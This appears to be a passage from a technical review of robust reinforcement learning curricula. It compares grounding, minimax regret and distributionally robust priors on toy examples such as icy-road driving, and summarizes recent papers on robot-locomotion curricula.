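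A developer can guard against this by giving every physically possible value some probability. This usually does little harm, but the exact probability matters when an outcome is catastrophic. Suppose driving fast on ice loses 10,000 points instead of 40, and there is no early slip to reveal the ice. The student should drive slowly if the chance of ice is 0.1 percent, but fast if it is 0.01 percent. The policy would then depend on an arbitrary number that the developer chose only to avoid zero.

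### Grounding or minimax regret

The choice between grounding the student and training it for minimax regret depends on how much the developer trusts the estimate of the true distribution. Beukman and colleagues describe UED as a response to "decision under ignorance", meaning extreme uncertainty about the environment. They contrast it with research on robust Markov decision processes, which often starts from a model with estimation errors. Jiang similarly objects that simple randomization over a large space of environments requires arbitrary assumptions about the distribution.

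However, grounding can compete with minimax regret even when the developer has little data. In the fruit game with apple correct 70 percent of the time, the minimax-regret student eats the apple 3 times in 13, or 23 percent of the time. Grounding with 20 samples produces an apple-eating student 24 percent of the time, so both methods average a return of 2.79. If the true probability is between about 0.70 and 0.77, minimax regret does better, but by less than 0.06 points. Outside that range, grounding with 20 samples does better on average. At 0.99, it earns 2.97 points and minimax regret earns 0.76.

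The stronger argument for minimax regret is that the developer may have collected samples somewhere unlike where the student will work. Suppose apple is correct 90 percent of the time where the developer collected data but only 30 percent of the time where the student will work. The grounded student eats the apple and averages 0.9 points there, while the minimax-regret student averages 5.59. More data from the same place would make the developer more confident in the 90 percent estimate without correcting it.

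A developer who uses minimax regret because they doubt the estimated distribution still has to decide which levels are possible and justify that list. If the fruit game also included a level where the correct banana earns 30 points, and this level looked like the others, the minimax-regret student would eat the banana 10 times in 11 instead of 10 in 13, no matter how often the new level occurred.

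Beukman and colleagues cite a compromise by Garcin and others, who use a small sample from the distribution of interest to guide level generation.

### Guarding against distributions near the estimate

A developer can also treat the estimate as roughly right and prepare for errors up to a certain size. Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control*, apply this idea to control problems with a hidden parameter. They imagine an adversary that may change the prior once, before the episode starts, but can't change how the system behaves for a given value of the parameter. In the notation used here, the policy maximizes

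min over P′ of Σ_θ′ P′(θ′) · V^θ′(π), where D_KL(P′ ‖ P̂) ≤ δ

P̂ is the estimated prior, and V^θ′(π) is the policy's expected return when the hidden parameter is θ′. The radius δ limits how far the adversary can move from the estimate, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With δ = 0, this is ordinary grounding. For a fixed policy, the worst prior usually has a simple form:

P′(θ′) ∝ P̂(θ′) · exp(−V^θ′(π)/λ)

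The adversary makes a value more common if the policy does badly on it, with λ chosen so that the change moves the distribution by the full allowed distance δ. A weakness-seeking teacher distorts the distribution in a similar way, but here the developer limits the distortion.

The table applies this to the driving example, where 5 percent of real roads are icy.

| Estimated ice | Radius δ | Most ice the adversary can choose | Resulting policy | Average on real roads |
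|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1% | Always fast | 7.5 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 2.7% | Slow only after a slip | 8.5 |
| 5% | 0 | 5% | Slow only after a slip | 8.5 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 13.2% | Slow only after a slip | 8.5 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 17.3% | Always slow | 6.0 |

In the second row, a small radius corrects the policy even though the allowed range doesn't reach the true 5 percent. In the last row, a large radius makes a student with a perfect estimate too cautious. The method also can't correct for an estimate that contains too much ice, because the adversary would only add more.

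The adversary lowers return rather than regret, so the result can differ from a compromise with minimax regret. Suppose the developer estimates that apple is correct 80 percent of the time and sets δ to 0.05. The allowed range is then about 66 to 92 percent. The robust student eats the apple 10 times in 13, which earns 2.31 points on average whatever the true probability is. The minimax-regret student eats the banana 10 times in 13, which earns 2.79 points on average if the true probability is 70 percent.

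Blanchet and colleagues tested their method on a simulated control problem with a deliberately wrong prior. Over 100 runs, a controller that used a single estimate of the hidden parameter fell 3.6 points short of one given the true value, with a standard deviation of 13.0. The robust controller fell short by 0.8 to 1.3 points, depending on δ, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

They also compared investment strategies on S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024, using the Sharpe ratio, which measures return above the risk-free rate relative to volatility. The table shows the results for two priors, the second of which is closer to the data.

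| Strategy | First prior | Second prior |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the prior | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Adversary changes the prior once | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| Adversary acts at every moment | −0.22 | −0.24 |

A strategy using a single estimate scored 0.02. Each figure has a reported spread of about 0.3, so the gain over trusting the prior is less certain than the gain over the strategy that assumes an adversary at every moment. Blanchet and colleagues attribute that strategy's poor results to excessive pessimism, since its adversary regains full power at each step.

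*Robust Successor Features* (2026) similarly criticizes worst-case analysis as overly pessimistic for assuming a hostile environment. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) optimizes for the worst model in a set, which guarantees a minimum return if the true model is in the set. If the set contains an icy road and a dry one, the resulting policy drives slowly on both. According to *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fixing the size of the allowed error throughout training can make learning unstable or the policy too conservative, so its method adjusts the size during training.

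When the adversary changes the prior only once, the problem no longer splits into separate decisions at each step, so standard dynamic programming doesn't apply. The Kullback–Leibler limit also prevents the adversary from assigning probability to any value that the estimate gives probability zero, so a developer who rules out ice gets no protection against it. Distances based on moving probability between values could avoid this. Blanchet and colleagues mention them but leave the heavier computation to future work.

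Their experiments didn't involve a curriculum. In principle, SAMPLR could use the adversary's prior in its belief model, and the developer would recalculate that prior as the student improves. This would protect against moderate errors while letting the teacher choose how much ice the student practices on. The combination is untested, and the changing prior might make training less stable.

### What recent curricula assume

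Researchers often test recent curricula for physical parameters on ranges they chose themselves, without reporting how common each value would be in deployment. *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies*, for example, defines its objective as the average return over a uniform distribution, and its final test draws 500 environments uniformly from the full ranges. In the walking task, friction runs from 2.0 to 3.0 and pit frequency from 0 to 0.2. The paper doesn't report deployment frequencies or correct for them. Its penalty on distribution shift compares each stage of the curriculum with the previous one, not with a target distribution.

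CICS can't arise over these parameters in the paper's tests, because the policy receives their values as input. A real robot would have to measure or infer its friction, and how often each friction value appeared in training could then affect what the policy learns.

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared fourteen curricula on five simulated four-legged robots. The policy can't see the terrain, so the choice of levels could bias its beliefs about what lies ahead. The researchers set the terrain ranges so that random levels were neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable for one of the robots, which makes them a useful benchmark but not an estimate of real terrain. As in naive grounding, they drew the physics parameters separately from the curriculum, but they used randomization ranges rather than measured frequencies.

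The results on the Go1 robot show that the ranking of training methods can depend heavily on the test distribution. Training only on easy terrain solved about 62 percent of moderately difficult random levels, as did an adaptive curriculum, which adjusts difficulty to the robot's success. On structured terrain such as stairs and trenches, which neither method had trained on, the easy-terrain method solved 38.6 percent and the adaptive curriculum 45.8 percent.

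Domain randomization trained on levels drawn uniformly at full difficulty, and one of the tests used the same distribution. Even on that test, it was not among the best methods for any robot. Gilewicz and colleagues did not test for CICS, but this result shows that training on the test distribution doesn't guarantee the best performance when training time is limited.

The range of levels chosen can also affect the curriculum. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) examined how its method, SHED, depends on the environments used to evaluate the student during training. In a lunar-landing task, the student did much worse on new levels when most of these evaluation environments had unreasonable parameter values.
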